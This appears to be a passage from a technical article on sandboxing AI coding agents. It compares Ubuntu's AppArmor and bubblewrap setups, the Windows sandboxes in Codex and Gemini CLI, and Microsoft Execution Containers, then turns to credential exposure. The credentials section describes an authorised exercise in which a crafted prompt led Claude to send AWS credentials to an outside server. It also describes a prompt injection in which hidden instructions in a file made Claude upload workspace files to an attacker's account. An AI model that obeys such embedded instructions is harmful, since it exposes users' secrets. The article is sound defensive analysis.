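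Linux distributions already had a switch that turned off unprivileged user namespaces entirely, but using it broke desktop environments, Flatpak and container tools, so Ubuntu's developers considered it suitable only for emergencies. To restrict programs individually, they used AppArmor, a kernel security system that applies a profile of rules to a program, usually identified by its path. Under the new restriction, an ordinary program can make full use of a user namespace only if its profile contains the rule `userns`. Ubuntu offered this restriction as an option in version 23.10 and turned it on by default in 24.04.

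Ubuntu's developers searched their package archive for programs with a legitimate need for unprivileged user namespaces and wrote profiles for them. At first they deliberately left out `bwrap`. Garcia writes in *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* that `bwrap` can start any program in a new user namespace and comes with every Ubuntu desktop, so malware could launch itself through it.

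The argument against the restriction is that programs use these namespaces to protect their users. In the discussion under Garcia's report, Martin Pitt, who was testing the server administration tool Cockpit, wrote that the change broke its desktop launcher. The launcher isolates a web server and a browser in a user namespace, which Pitt called "absolutely crucial for its security". John Johansen, an AppArmor developer, replied that the breakage was intended. He said Ubuntu was compiling a list of programs that use the feature, and that Cockpit could have a profile.

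According to Debian's *bubblewrap kernel requirements*, turning off unprivileged user namespaces makes some attacks on the kernel harder, but it also stops some programs from sandboxing themselves. One example is the library that uses bubblewrap to confine image decoders, so that a malicious picture can't take over the user's account when a thumbnail is made. Debian allows unprivileged user namespaces by default.

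Administrators could once avoid the dispute by marking `bwrap` to run with full administrator rights no matter who started it, so that it didn't need a user namespace. But any bug in `bwrap` could then give an ordinary user control of the whole machine, and Debian lists three that did, the latest from 2026. Bubblewrap 0.12.0 no longer supports this arrangement. McVittie argues that the risk is no longer worth taking because nearly all modern distributions support unprivileged user namespaces.

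The security company Qualys found three ways around Ubuntu's restriction. One uses BusyBox, a general-purpose shell that comes with standard Ubuntu installations and whose broad profile allows user namespaces. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* argues that these are not vulnerabilities, because a successful bypass gives an attacker only what most distributions allow anyway. It recommends further hardening settings and maintains that imperfect protection is better than none.

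Ubuntu says the restriction helps most when an attacker has taken over a confined program or can't get from a flawed program to a general-purpose shell. A coding agent's command usually starts in such a shell, so unless the user has applied the extra hardening, the restriction is a fairly weak defence against a hostile command that runs without a sandbox.

The restriction affected even Ubuntu's own software. In September 2025, several desktop components in test versions of the live image, the system that runs from a USB stick, failed when they tried to sandbox themselves with `bwrap`. The fix was to turn off the restriction in the live image (Hudson-Doyle, 2025, *Cannot unshare userns in livecd*).

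### The failure of Codex 0.115.0

Ubuntu later did write a profile for `bwrap`, named `bwrap-userns-restrict`. It grants the use of user namespaces to the program at `/usr/bin/bwrap`. Codex 0.115.0 ran its own bundled copy from another location. On affected machines, *codex-core* records errors such as these:

```
bwrap: setting up uid map: Permission denied
bwrap: loopback: Failed RTM_NEWADDR: Operation not permitted
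```

The second message comes from late in the setup, when bubblewrap already had its network namespace but lacked permission to assign an address to the loopback interface. The system's `/usr/bin/bwrap` worked on the same machines, so a user who tested it would have found nothing wrong.

Loutfi warned in 2023 that programs installed at a different path might lose access. In the Ubuntu bug report *AppArmor user namespace creation restrictions cause many applications to crash with SIGTRAP*, a developer who shipped applications with a custom build of bubblewrap asked whether those applications would ever work on Ubuntu again. Someone replied, advising the developer to install the custom build at a fixed path and add a profile for it.

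On 17 March 2026, OpenAI changed Codex to prefer the system's copy of Bubblewrap, `/usr/bin/bwrap`, with the bundled copy as a fallback and a warning at startup. Eight days later, the developers made Codex work with old versions of `bwrap` that lack an option it otherwise uses. Switching to the bundled copy would have been simpler, but they kept using the system's copy because the distribution's package also brings the AppArmor rules.

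Codex now uses the first `bwrap` it finds on the search path, excluding the current working directory. Without that exclusion, Codex could run a fake `bwrap` that an agent had written to its workspace. If a copy from another package manager comes first on the search path, the user could still run into the original problem, because the profile applies to `/usr/bin/bwrap`.

### A profile for bwrap or a global switch

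A user whose sandbox still fails on Ubuntu can either give `bwrap` a profile or turn the restriction off. OpenAI's documentation has offered both. One version of its page gives only the command that turns the restriction off for every program:

```
sudo sysctl -w kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns=0
```

Another version recommends loading Ubuntu's profile and using this command only if the profile is unavailable or doesn't help. Ubuntu 25.04 already has the profile in place, but on 24.04 the user has to install an extra package and copy the profile from it.

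Anthropic's *Sandboxing* page instead has the user create a new profile, whose core is:

```
profile bwrap /usr/bin/bwrap flags=(unconfined) {
  userns,
}
```

The word `unconfined` means that the profile imposes no limits of its own, and `userns` allows the use of user namespaces. Anthropic says the profile applies only to `bwrap`, not to the commands inside the sandbox. But any program on the machine can start `bwrap`, and Ubuntu's developers originally declined to ship this kind of open profile for it. Ubuntu's own profile is stricter because it denies administrator-like rights to the programs that `bwrap` starts.

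| Remedy | Effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu's `bwrap-userns-restrict` | `bwrap` can build a sandbox, but programs inside get no administrator-like rights | Programs that create their own sandboxes may fail inside it |
| Anthropic's profile | `bwrap` works without AppArmor limits | Malware can start itself through `bwrap` |
| Global switch | Every program can use user namespaces | Removes Ubuntu's extra protection for the kernel |

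Ubuntu's profile is the best choice where it works, because it lets the harness create its sandbox and gives a hostile command inside little extra access to the kernel. It is likely to break some commands, such as test suites that start Chromium, because the browser uses namespaces to confine its own renderers.

Turning the restriction off globally leaves Ubuntu with roughly the defaults of other distributions, and a change made with this command lasts only until the next restart. For a developer who would otherwise run the agent with no sandbox, turning it off is probably the smaller risk. An unsandboxed command can overwrite `~/.zshrc` without an exploit, while an attack on the kernel needs a suitable bug.

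Other software can weaken the restriction without the user noticing. According to Ubuntu, the container manager LXD turns it off while running. In *AppArmor user namespace creation restrictions cause many applications to crash with SIGTRAP*, Sam (2024) asked whether an attacker could bypass the restriction just as easily through Podman or Flatpak where either is installed. That depends on the profiles those programs have, and `aa-status` can list the profiles that leave programs unconfined.

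### Running bubblewrap inside a container

Many developers run their agents in a container, which on Linux is a set of namespaces with its own file system. Starting `bwrap` there puts one sandbox inside another, and this can fail in two places.

When an ordinary user starts `bwrap`, it automatically creates a user namespace, which gives it the rights it needs to create the other namespaces. It skips this step for root, which normally has those rights already. Root inside a container often lacks them, so Codex's sandbox failed in such containers with "Creating new namespace failed", as OpenAI's *fix(linux-sandbox): always unshare bwrap userns* explains. Codex now always passes `--unshare-user`, which makes `bwrap` create the user namespace first even for root. This doesn't help if the container forbids new user namespaces.

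The second is `/proc`, the virtual file system through which Linux shows running processes and some kernel settings. Container programs usually cover parts of it. The kernel won't let a nested user namespace mount a fresh copy, because the copy would expose the covered parts. `bwrap` then fails with the message "Can't mount proc on /newroot/proc: Operation not permitted". Codex's helper has a `--no-proc` option that skips the mount.

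For this case, Claude Code has a setting called `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`, which makes the container's existing `/proc` visible inside the sandbox. A command can then see information about other processes in the container, such as their names and command-line arguments. If someone passed a password to a program as an argument, a malicious dependency could read it.

Anthropic's documentation says that the setting "considerably weakens security" and should be used only where the container already provides the necessary isolation. Whether it does depends on what the container can reach. A container that holds only the project and has limited network access may be enough by itself, but one that includes the developer's home directory is not, because a command that escapes the inner sandbox could access the same SSH keys and shell settings as on the host.

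## Building a sandbox on Windows

Windows had no ready-made way to confine an agent's commands inside a developer's own project, so OpenAI's developers built one for Codex from process tokens, file permissions and firewall rules. In September 2025, Codex users on Windows still had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or let Codex run everything without limits. Gemini CLI instead changes the trust labels on files, and Claude Code has a sandbox only inside a Linux system on the Windows machine. In October 2026, Microsoft released its own sandbox, which Codex's developers have begun to support.

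### Identifiers, access lists and tokens

Windows attaches permissions to security identifiers, or SIDs. Every user account, group and login session has one. For example, the SID of the local administrators group is `S-1-5-32-544`.

Each file has an access control list (ACL), whose entries allow or deny certain operations to certain SIDs. One entry might let the user Sam write to the file, and another might let a group read it. A directory can pass its entries on to everything inside it.

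A process has a token, which contains the SIDs of its user and that user's groups. When the process tries to open a file, the kernel compares the token with the file's ACL. Child processes normally get a copy of their parent's token.

A program can create a restricted version of a token and start another process with it, as Chromium does for its renderers. Windows also accepts synthetic SIDs, which belong to no real user or group. A harness can invent one and use it in ACLs and tokens without affecting anything else on the machine.

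### Three options that OpenAI rejected

AppContainer is Windows' built-in sandbox for applications. A process inside one starts with almost no access, and its developers declare in advance which capabilities it needs, such as connecting to the internet. This suits a program whose needs are known in advance, but Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and any other program the model calls, so Wiesen's team considered AppContainer too narrow.

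Windows Sandbox starts a disposable virtual machine with a fresh Windows desktop and discards everything in it when the session ends. It provides strong isolation and runs almost any program. But Codex has to work on the developer's actual project with the developer's own tools, and a separate desktop would need its own setup and a way to exchange files with the host. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

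OpenAI also considered integrity levels, which rank files and processes by how far Windows trusts them. A process can't write to a file with a higher level than its own, even if the file's ACL would allow it. Ordinary files and programs are at the medium level. Codex could have run its commands at the low level and relabelled the workspace as low, so that the commands could write there but not to the rest of Sam's files. This would not have required administrator rights. Wiesen rejected it because the label would open the workspace to writes from every low-integrity process on the machine.

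### The unelevated sandbox

Codex's first design also worked without administrator rights, or "elevation", so OpenAI calls it the unelevated sandbox. It runs each command with a write-restricted token. Such a token carries an extra list of SIDs, and Windows makes two checks before it allows a write:

```
write allowed =  the user's own SIDs permit it
                 AND
                 at least one SID on the restricted list permits it
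```

Reading requires only the first check, so a command can read whatever Sam can read. To apply the `npm test` policy, Codex would do the following:

1. It creates a synthetic SID named `sandbox-write`.
2. It adds an entry to the ACL of `C:\Users\sam\work\app` that lets this SID write, execute and delete. It does the same for any directories that Sam has listed under `writable_roots` in the settings, which is where the policy's temporary directory would go.
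3. It adds entries that deny the SID write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` inside the workspace.
4. It starts `npm test` with a write-restricted token. The restricted list contains `sandbox-write`, the SID of the current login session and `Everyone`, a built-in group that covers all users.

The two checks then give these results:

| File | Sam's own SIDs | Restricted list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
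| `coverage\index.html` in the workspace | Allowed | `sandbox-write` is allowed | Write succeeds |
| Sam's PowerShell profile | Allowed | No SID is allowed | Write fails |
| `.git\config` in the workspace | Allowed | `sandbox-write` is denied | Write fails |
| A file in a folder open to `Everyone` | Allowed | `Everyone` is allowed | Write succeeds |

The PowerShell profile is the Windows counterpart of `~/.zshrc`. The last row shows a gap in the sandbox. `Everyone` is presumably on the list because ordinary programs have to write to some shared system objects, but its inclusion also gives a hostile test access to any carelessly shared folder. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation page *Windows*, Codex warns users when it finds such folders and advises them to remove the permission if they can.

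ACLs can deny access as well as allow it, so they protect `.git` more easily than Landlock does. But an ACL can't be attached to a directory that doesn't exist, so Codex would have to create a missing `.codex` directory before adding a deny entry to it, much as bubblewrap needs a placeholder to mount over.

The main drawback of this design is that it stores the rules on the disk. On a Mac, Codex writes a new profile for each command, and the profile disappears when the process ends. On Windows, it has to change the ACLs of the files themselves, which can take a long time in a large workspace and may have to be repeated whenever the policy changes. The ACL entries also remain after the command ends, so a harness should use a different SID for each project. Otherwise, a test in one project could write to every other project the harness had ever opened.

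### A network block that programs can ignore

A write-restricted token doesn't close the network. Windows Firewall could, but adding rules to it generally takes administrator rights. In the unelevated sandbox, Codex therefore tried to make common tools fail by changing their environment variables, including these two:

```
HTTPS_PROXY=http://127.0.0.1:9
GIT_SSH_COMMAND=cmd /c exit 1
```

The first line sets the proxy address to a port on Sam's machine where nothing is listening, so npm fails when it tries to download a package through it. Codex gives the same address to two similar variables, one of them for Git. It exempts local connections through `NO_PROXY`, so a test can still connect to a server it has started. The second line replaces Git's SSH program with a command that immediately reports failure.

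Codex also put a directory with fake `ssh` and `scp` scripts at the front of the search path. It changed the order in which Windows tries file extensions so that the shell would find these scripts before the real programs.

These measures work only if a program follows them, which is why Wiesen calls the block "advisory". Claude Code also uses `HTTPS_PROXY`, but on a Mac, Seatbelt blocks direct connections from programs that don't use the proxy. The unelevated sandbox has nothing to block those connections, so a malicious dependency can read Sam's SSH key and send it directly to an attacker. Many harmless programs would also bypass the block because they use their own network code.

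Administrator rights alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because Windows Firewall had no rule that matched only the sandboxed commands:

- A rule for a user would block all of Sam's programs, since the commands ran under Sam's account.
- A rule for `codex.exe` wouldn't cover Git or Python, and a rule for `python.exe` would block Python everywhere on the machine.
- A rule for a port or an address would be both too broad and too narrow. Blocking port 443, for instance, would stop Sam's browser from opening most websites and leave every other port open to the test.
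- The firewall can't match a SID on a token's restricted list, so `sandbox-write` was no help.

The commands needed a user identity of their own.

### The elevated sandbox

In its current design, Codex creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline account, whichever program sends it. Commands still run with a write-restricted token that lists the same kinds of SID, but the token now belongs to one of these accounts.

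This closes the gap in the `npm test` policy. If a dependency tries to connect directly, the firewall blocks the connection because it comes from the offline account. The file rules also become stricter, because the first of the two write checks now applies to the sandbox account. That account has no permission to change most of Sam's files, so a write to the PowerShell profile fails both checks.

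A separate program, `codex-windows-sandbox-setup.exe`, asks for an administrator's approval and sets up the sandbox. It creates the accounts and the firewall rule, and it stores the accounts' passwords in encrypted form where the accounts can't read them. If a command could read the passwords, it could log in as the online account and avoid the firewall. Because the setup is a separate program, the harness never has to run with administrator rights.

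The new accounts caused a problem with reading. Windows doesn't normally let one user read another's profile directory, so a sandboxed npm couldn't have read Sam's project or settings. The setup program therefore gives the sandbox accounts read access to a list of common places:

```
C:\Users\sam
C:\Windows
C:\Program Files
C:\Program Files (x86)
C:\ProgramData
```

Adding these permissions can take a while, so the setup program does it in the background, and a command might fail to read a file at first but succeed later. If a tool is in a directory without these permissions, Sam can run `/sandbox-add-read-dir` followed by the directory's path to let sandboxed commands read it for the rest of the session. Separate accounts could have kept Sam's credentials out of reach, but the permission on `C:\Users\sam` removes that protection.

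In both designs, Codex by default runs commands on a private, invisible desktop, as Chromium does with its renderers.

### Why Codex needs a separate runner

`codex.exe` runs as Sam and has to start `npm test` as `CodexSandboxOffline`. Wiesen's team first tried having the harness log in as the offline account, make a restricted version of that account's token and start the command with it. The last step didn't work reliably because it needs a privilege that ordinary users' programs lack.

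Windows makes an exception when a process starts a child with a restricted version of its own token. The unelevated sandbox could rely on this, because the harness was restricting Sam's token and was itself running as Sam. For the elevated sandbox, OpenAI needed a process that already belonged to the offline account, so it added a small program called `codex-command-runner.exe`:

1. `codex.exe` starts the runner as `CodexSandboxOffline`, using the stored password. The runner's token has no extra restrictions yet.
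2. The runner opens its own token, finds the SID of its login session and creates a write-restricted version of the token.
3. The runner starts `npm test` with the restricted token.

The processes then look like this:

```
codex.exe                        Sam, ordinary token
└─ codex-command-runner.exe      CodexSandboxOffline, ordinary token
   └─ npm test                   CodexSandboxOffline, write-restricted token
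      └─ jest                    the same restricted token
```

### Failed setups and leftover permissions

The elevated sandbox is hardest to install on managed company laptops. An employer's policy may forbid new local accounts or firewall changes, or the employee may be unable to approve the administrator prompt. Sometimes the setup creates the accounts, but Windows blocks them from logging in to run commands and returns error 1385.

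When setup of the elevated sandbox fails, Codex can switch to the unelevated one, which lacks the firewall rule. OpenAI describes the unelevated sandbox as a useful fallback but recommends getting the elevated version to work with the IT department's help. Moving a project to another directory or changing the machine's permissions can also break a sandbox that used to work.

Gadget Hacks reports that users have blamed Codex's permission changes for faults in other software. Some found entries for the sandbox accounts in the ACLs of entire secondary drives, and the entries remained after they uninstalled Codex. Others could no longer use SSH. Codex had added entries to the ACLs of their private key files, and OpenSSH on Windows refuses a private key if its ACL is too open.

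One user traced copy-protection failures in the Vivaldi browser and access errors in Cricut Design Space, a program for craft machines, to the same changes. Reinstalling the programs didn't help, but removing Codex's entries did, which is fairly good evidence that the entries were the cause. It doesn't show how common the problem is.

OpenAI replied that it was unlikely to narrow the read access soon and that users who objected could choose the unelevated sandbox. That mode runs commands as Sam, so it needs no new read permissions, but it again relies on a network block that any program can ignore.

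### Gemini CLI's low-integrity files

Gemini CLI's native Windows sandbox uses integrity levels, the approach OpenAI rejected. According to Google, it runs `icacls`, a Windows command for changing permissions, to assign the low integrity level to every file and directory the sandbox must write to. It skips system folders such as `C:\Windows`.

The labels stay after the session ends, and files that the sandbox created or changed keep the low level too. A user who wants the normal level back has to restore it by hand:

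```
icacls "C:\path\to\dir" /setintegritylevel Medium
```

To illustrate Wiesen's objection, suppose Sam has a document viewer whose developers made it run at low integrity in case a malicious document takes it over. Normally, the viewer can't change Sam's projects. After Gemini CLI has relabelled `C:\Users\sam\work\app`, a compromised viewer running under Sam's account can edit `package.json` there. The next time Sam runs `npm test` by hand, the attacker's script runs with all of Sam's permissions.

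Both tools leave changes on the disk. Gemini CLI's leftover labels weaken the project's protection, but Codex's entries for `sandbox-write` give unrelated programs no new access.

In return, integrity levels are much simpler to use. They require no extra accounts or passwords, and a low-integrity command still runs as Sam, so the harness doesn't have to add read permissions throughout the disk. But integrity levels don't control network connections, so a harness that relied on them alone would let a malicious dependency read the SSH key and send it out.

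As a precaution, users who already have a low-integrity workspace can reset its integrity labels when the agent's work is done, but few would think to check them after closing a terminal program. The sandbox is probably still better than none, because an attack through another program is less likely than a mistake by the agent.

### Claude Code and WSL2

Anthropic has not built a sandbox for native Windows, so Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed there. Anthropic advises Windows users who want a sandbox to run Claude Code inside WSL2, the second version of the Windows Subsystem for Linux. WSL2 runs a real Linux kernel in a lightweight virtual machine, so Claude Code can use bubblewrap and `socat` as it does on any Linux computer. WSL1 doesn't work because it imitates Linux on top of the Windows kernel and lacks the namespaces that bubblewrap needs. Codex dropped support for WSL1 in version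 0.115 for the same reason.

If a project's shared settings turn on Claude Code's sandbox, developers on Macs and Linux get it, but a colleague who starts Claude Code directly on Windows works without it. The team may wrongly assume that everyone is sandboxed. The setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` prevents Claude Code from running without the sandbox.

WSL2 runs Linux in a virtual machine but normally makes the Windows drive available at `/mnt/c`, so an unsandboxed command can still change Sam's documents there. Bubblewrap can prevent this by making that directory read-only, like the rest of the file system. Claude Code also needs its optional seccomp filter to stop a sandboxed command from launching Windows programs outside the sandbox.

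WSL2 suits a JavaScript project like Sam's, since Node.js and npm run well on Linux. Sam would have to install them again inside WSL2 and should move the project there too, because working on files under `/mnt/c` can be slow. A developer whose project needs Windows compilers or tests Windows programs gains much less, because those tools would have to run outside the Linux sandbox.

Codex users can also choose WSL2 and get the Linux sandbox. OpenAI recommends the native sandbox by default, saying that it is faster and equally secure. The security claim is reasonable for the elevated sandbox but not for the unelevated one, which doesn't remove the command's route to the internet altogether, as bubblewrap does in the Linux sandbox.

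Windows can now also run Linux containers through WSL. The feature became generally available in September 2026, and companies can disable it or restrict where container images come from (Pogorelec, 2026, *WSL containers are generally available on Windows*).

### Microsoft Execution Containers

In late 2025, Microsoft was testing a separate "agent workspace" for Windows, which it described as a private preview. Its newer project, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), is closer to what a coding agent's harness needs. The harness supplies a command and a list of what the command may access, and MXC selects an isolation mechanism and runs the command inside it.

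Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced MXC as an early preview in June and reported that GitHub Copilot CLI had already adopted it to confine the code that the CLI generates and runs. The announcement also quotes Wiesen on OpenAI's plans to combine Codex with MXC.

Microsoft announced the general availability of MXC on 7 October 2026 in *Microsoft Execution Containers*. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) reports that a stable version 1.0.0 for programs written in Rust, .NET and Node.js came out the same day. Millward (2026) writes in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft plans to let company administrators manage MXC "soon" through Intune, its device management service.

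In the preview's format, a policy for `npm test` would look roughly like this:

```
const tools = getAvailableToolsPolicy(process.env);

const config = createConfigFromPolicy({
  version: '0.6.0-alpha',
  filesystem: {
    readonlyPaths: tools.readonlyPaths,
    readwritePaths: ['C:\\Users\\sam\\work\\app',
                     'C:\\npm-test-tmp'],
  },
  network: { allowOutbound: false },
});
config.process.commandLine = 'npm test';
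```

The first line gets the directories of Sam's installed tools from the environment. Unlike Codex's two designs, this policy also has to list what the command may read, so the command can't read the SSH key unless one of the listed paths includes it. If npm needs a settings file that isn't on the list, the test fails.

*MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) examines the preview's source code and finds that its default mechanism on Windows builds on AppContainer, which Wiesen's team had considered too narrow for a coding agent. MXC addresses part of that objection by letting the harness list the files for each command, so the developer of npm doesn't have to declare anything. The harness still has to guess correctly what npm and its child processes will need.

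AppContainer also solves the firewall problem. Every container has its own SID, and Windows Firewall can match that SID, unlike one on a token's restricted list. A rule can therefore apply to one sandboxed command without a separate user account. If it only needs to block internet access, MXC can leave out the container's `internetClient` capability.

For the file rules, Holmwood found three methods, from which MXC picks the best one available on the machine:

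1. It passes the whole policy to a new Windows function, `CreateProcessInSandbox`, and Windows sets up the restrictions.
2. It registers the allowed paths with a Windows service that controls the container's access to files. Normal builds of the June preview left this method out.
3. It adds entries for the container's SID to the ACLs of the real files, as Codex does for `sandbox-write`.

With the third method, MXC records each entry and removes it when the command ends. If a crash prevents this, MXC removes the entry the next time it starts. This should avoid the leftover permissions that Codex users complained about, but it requires a good deal of extra code.

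MXC can also create a separate user account for an agent and run its commands in a separate session, an approach similar to Codex's elevated sandbox. Sharing a top-level directory such as `C:\Windows` gives the agent's account access to everything beneath it, which MXC's developers call "catastrophic" in a source code comment. As an emergency measure, they made MXC ignore requests to share drive roots and several system directories. Codex's setup program gives its own accounts read access to some of the same directories.

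MXC is now generally available, but how well it resists hostile code is less clear. During the preview, Microsoft warned in the project's README that some generated policies were too permissive and that nobody should treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. It promised to fix the known cases before general availability. On Windows, the preview also didn't support denied paths, so a policy couldn't allow access to a directory while blocking part of it. The general release suggests Microsoft now considers the known problems fixed, but attempts by outsiders to break out of version 1.0 would be better evidence of how well it confines hostile code.

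Microsoft's intended setup for local agents is similar to Codex's. In Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the agent stays in the user's session while its tool calls and generated code can run inside containers.

### The mxc option in Codex

OpenAI connected Codex to MXC in a series of source-code changes in September 2026, which Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026) records. Since 17 September, the code has accepted `windows.sandbox = "mxc"` alongside the `elevated` and `unelevated` settings. Five days later, the developers added `features.prefer_mxc`, which is off by default. When enabled, it uses MXC if the machine supports it and otherwise keeps the configured sandbox. The records don't identify a release in which OpenAI offers MXC to users.

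If MXC is missing, a user who selects `mxc` gets an error, because Codex won't fall back to another sandbox. With `prefer_mxc`, Codex instead chooses a sandbox while loading its settings and doesn't switch to a weaker one if a command later fails.

For Sam, the main attraction would be the simpler setup. Codex treats MXC as ready to use and skips the prompts for the older sandboxes, avoiding the step that often fails on company laptops. The machine does need a recent version of Windows 11, and the preview required version 24H2.

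MXC is weaker than the elevated sandbox in at least one respect, because by default it doesn't run commands on a private desktop. Codex at first rejected any request to use MXC with one. MXC has its own restrictions on access to the clipboard and other windows, so the effect of not having a private desktop depends on which of those restrictions Codex turns on.

When Codex gives an MXC command network access through its proxy, the command can also connect directly to servers on Sam's machine. MXC can't block these local connections in one direction only, so Codex allows them by default and rejects a configuration that forbids them. The proxy still filters internet addresses, but a hostile test could connect to a development database that Sam had left running without a password.

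Company administrators may also need to update their rules. Codex's `allowed_sandbox_implementations` setting limits which Windows sandboxes employees can use, but it covers only the elevated and unelevated designs, so permitting just the elevated one doesn't rule out MXC.

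## Credentials that sandboxed commands can read

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup work, but one step had Claude read a file of Amazon cloud credentials and send the encoded contents to an outside server. The colleague ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

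This was an authorised security exercise. Anthropic's safeguards inside the model are designed to detect actions that the user didn't ask for, but here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. The company concluded that only limits outside the model would have worked: a network control that blocks the upload regardless of the reason, and a file rule that blocks access to the `~/.aws` directory.

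The 24 successes in 25 attempts came from a single prompt written to succeed, so they don't show how often such attacks work in general, though an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

The `npm test` policy includes the network limit but not the file limit. Seatbelt, bubblewrap and Windows file permissions can all block file reads, so the harder problem is deciding which files to block.

### Why reading is open by default

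By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read the whole disk, including credential files, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*. Codex's usual workspace mode and Gemini CLI's default Seatbelt profile also allow broad reading.

The main reason is that development tools keep their programs, caches and settings all over the home directory. makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, a note from a software company, gives a realistic example. Its settings block reading in the home directory and then re-open these places:

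```
.                          the current project
~/.rbenv                   Ruby versions
~/.nvm                     Node.js versions
~/.cache/node/corepack     downloaded package managers
~/.cache/ms-playwright     browsers for automated tests
~/.claude                  Claude Code's own settings
~/projects/another-project
```

The settings also let commands write to `~/.local/share/pnpm`, where the package manager pnpm keeps its files. A team that uses Rust would need a different list, probably including `~/.cargo`. That directory holds the Rust build tool and downloaded packages, but it can also hold a file with the developer's package registry token. The problem is worse with `~/.npmrc`, because that one file can hold both npm's settings and its token.

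Leaving reads open avoids the work of listing every path that commands need to read. A path missing from such a list can break a build, and a developer whose builds keep failing may turn the sandbox off.

When sandboxed commands can read secrets, only the network block stops them from sending those secrets out, and developers often have to relax it to install packages. A server allowed for downloads may also accept uploads. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Hidden instructions in a file made Claude upload other files from the workspace to Anthropic's own service, using an attacker's account key. The proxy permitted the connection because Cowork can't work without that service. Anthropic now thinks of allowing a domain as granting access to every function it offers.

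### Secrets on developers' machines

Some of the best evidence of what a thief would find comes from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack through npm packages that began in November 2025. It stole credentials from the machines it reached and published them in GitHub repositories it created with stolen tokens. A sandbox that allowed connections to GitHub could therefore have let the credentials out.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* analyses the stolen data and reports 33,185 different secrets (passwords, tokens and keys that programs use to log in) on 6,943 compromised machines. These secrets appeared 294,842 times in total, or about nine times each on average. This suggests that hiding one well-known credential file can leave the same secret readable elsewhere, although some of the copies were probably on different machines.

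Servers that build and test software automatically made up 59% of the machines, so at most 41% were personal computers. The averages therefore don't describe a typical laptop. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells a tool that scans developers' machines for secrets.

Stolen credentials can keep working for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

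The same report found secrets in 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool alone, since developers decide what to publish. The comparison also doesn't account for differences between projects. People may use Claude Code more for new applications that connect to many online services and so need more keys.

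These figures suggest that a hostile command that can read any file would often find something worth stealing, sometimes without leaving the project, though none of them measures how many secrets have been stolen through a coding agent. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for MCP servers, and 2,117 of them were still valid. Popular setup guides often tell users to put keys directly in these files. If such a file is in the workspace, blocking access to the home directory doesn't hide it.

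### Environment variables

File rules also don't protect credentials in environment variables. These are named values, such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, that each process keeps in its own memory and normally copies to its children. If a developer's `~/.zshrc` sets `NPM_TOKEN`, the terminal passes the token to the harness, which can pass it to the shell, npm, jest and every dependency that jest loads.

A dependency can get the token with the expression `process.env.NPM_TOKEN`. This reads the process's own memory and opens no file, so there is no file access for the kernel to check. Likewise, a rule that hides `~/.aws` does not protect an AWS key stored in an environment variable.

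Claude Code's `env` setting defines variables, but it is a poor place for secrets. Anthropic warns that the values are plain text in the settings file and reach every process Claude Code starts. For API credentials, Anthropic recommends a helper program instead.

A process can sometimes read the environment variables of other processes too. According to Anthropic, Claude Code normally runs the process-listing command `ps` without asking the user, but it asks first if the options could make `ps` print those variables. Under bubblewrap, a private process namespace hides the processes outside the sandbox.

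The simplest protection is to start the agent without the variable:

```
env -u NPM_TOKEN codex
```

This works with any harness, but the agent's commands then can't use the token at all.

### Deny rules and minimal reads in Codex

Codex's permission profiles, which are still in beta, combine rules for files and the network. OpenAI's *Permissions* defines three values for a path: `read`, `write` and `deny`. The last blocks both reading and writing. A developer who wants Codex's normal workspace rules without the best-known credential files could write:

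```
default_permissions = "no-keys"

[permissions.no-keys]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.no-keys.filesystem]
"~/.ssh" = "deny"
"~/.aws" = "deny"
glob_scan_max_depth = 3

[permissions.no-keys.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

The last rule hides `.env` files from commands in the workspace, and the depth setting limits Codex's search for them on Linux and Windows.

A rule for a more specific path overrides a rule for a broader one, so a developer can deny access to `~/Documents` and still make `~/Documents/codex` writable. If two rules name the same path, `deny` overrides `write`, and `write` overrides `read`.

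This profile protects only the places its author remembered. The safer approach is to replace the two rules for `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws` with rules that close the whole disk and re-open what the tools need:

```
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
"~/.nvm" = "read"
```

`:minimal` stands for a set of system and runtime paths that common tools require. The workspace stays writable because its rule is more specific than the one for `:root`. If the developer forgets a tool's directory, a build fails and the mistake is obvious, whereas forgetting a credential file in the first profile causes no failure and may go unnoticed until someone steals the credential.

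If any configuration file that Codex loads contains `sandbox_mode`, or the user starts Codex with `--sandbox`, Codex normally uses its older sandbox settings instead of the profile, and none of these rules apply. Anyone adding deny rules should remove the old settings and then check that a sandboxed command can't read a denied file. The rules also don't apply to MCP servers or to commands that the user allows to run outside the sandbox.

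On Windows, the unelevated sandbox can't enforce every combination of read and write rules. Codex doesn't run a command if it can't apply the requested policy.

### Three kinds of read limit in Claude Code

Claude Code has a permission rule, a sandbox setting and a broader block, and they cover different ways of reading a file.

| Limit | Claude's file tools | `cat` in a shell command | A script that opens the file itself |
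|---|---|---|---|
| `Read` deny rule, sandbox off | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| `Read` deny rule, sandbox on | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| `sandbox.filesystem.denyRead` | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Block on reads outside working directories, sandbox on | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

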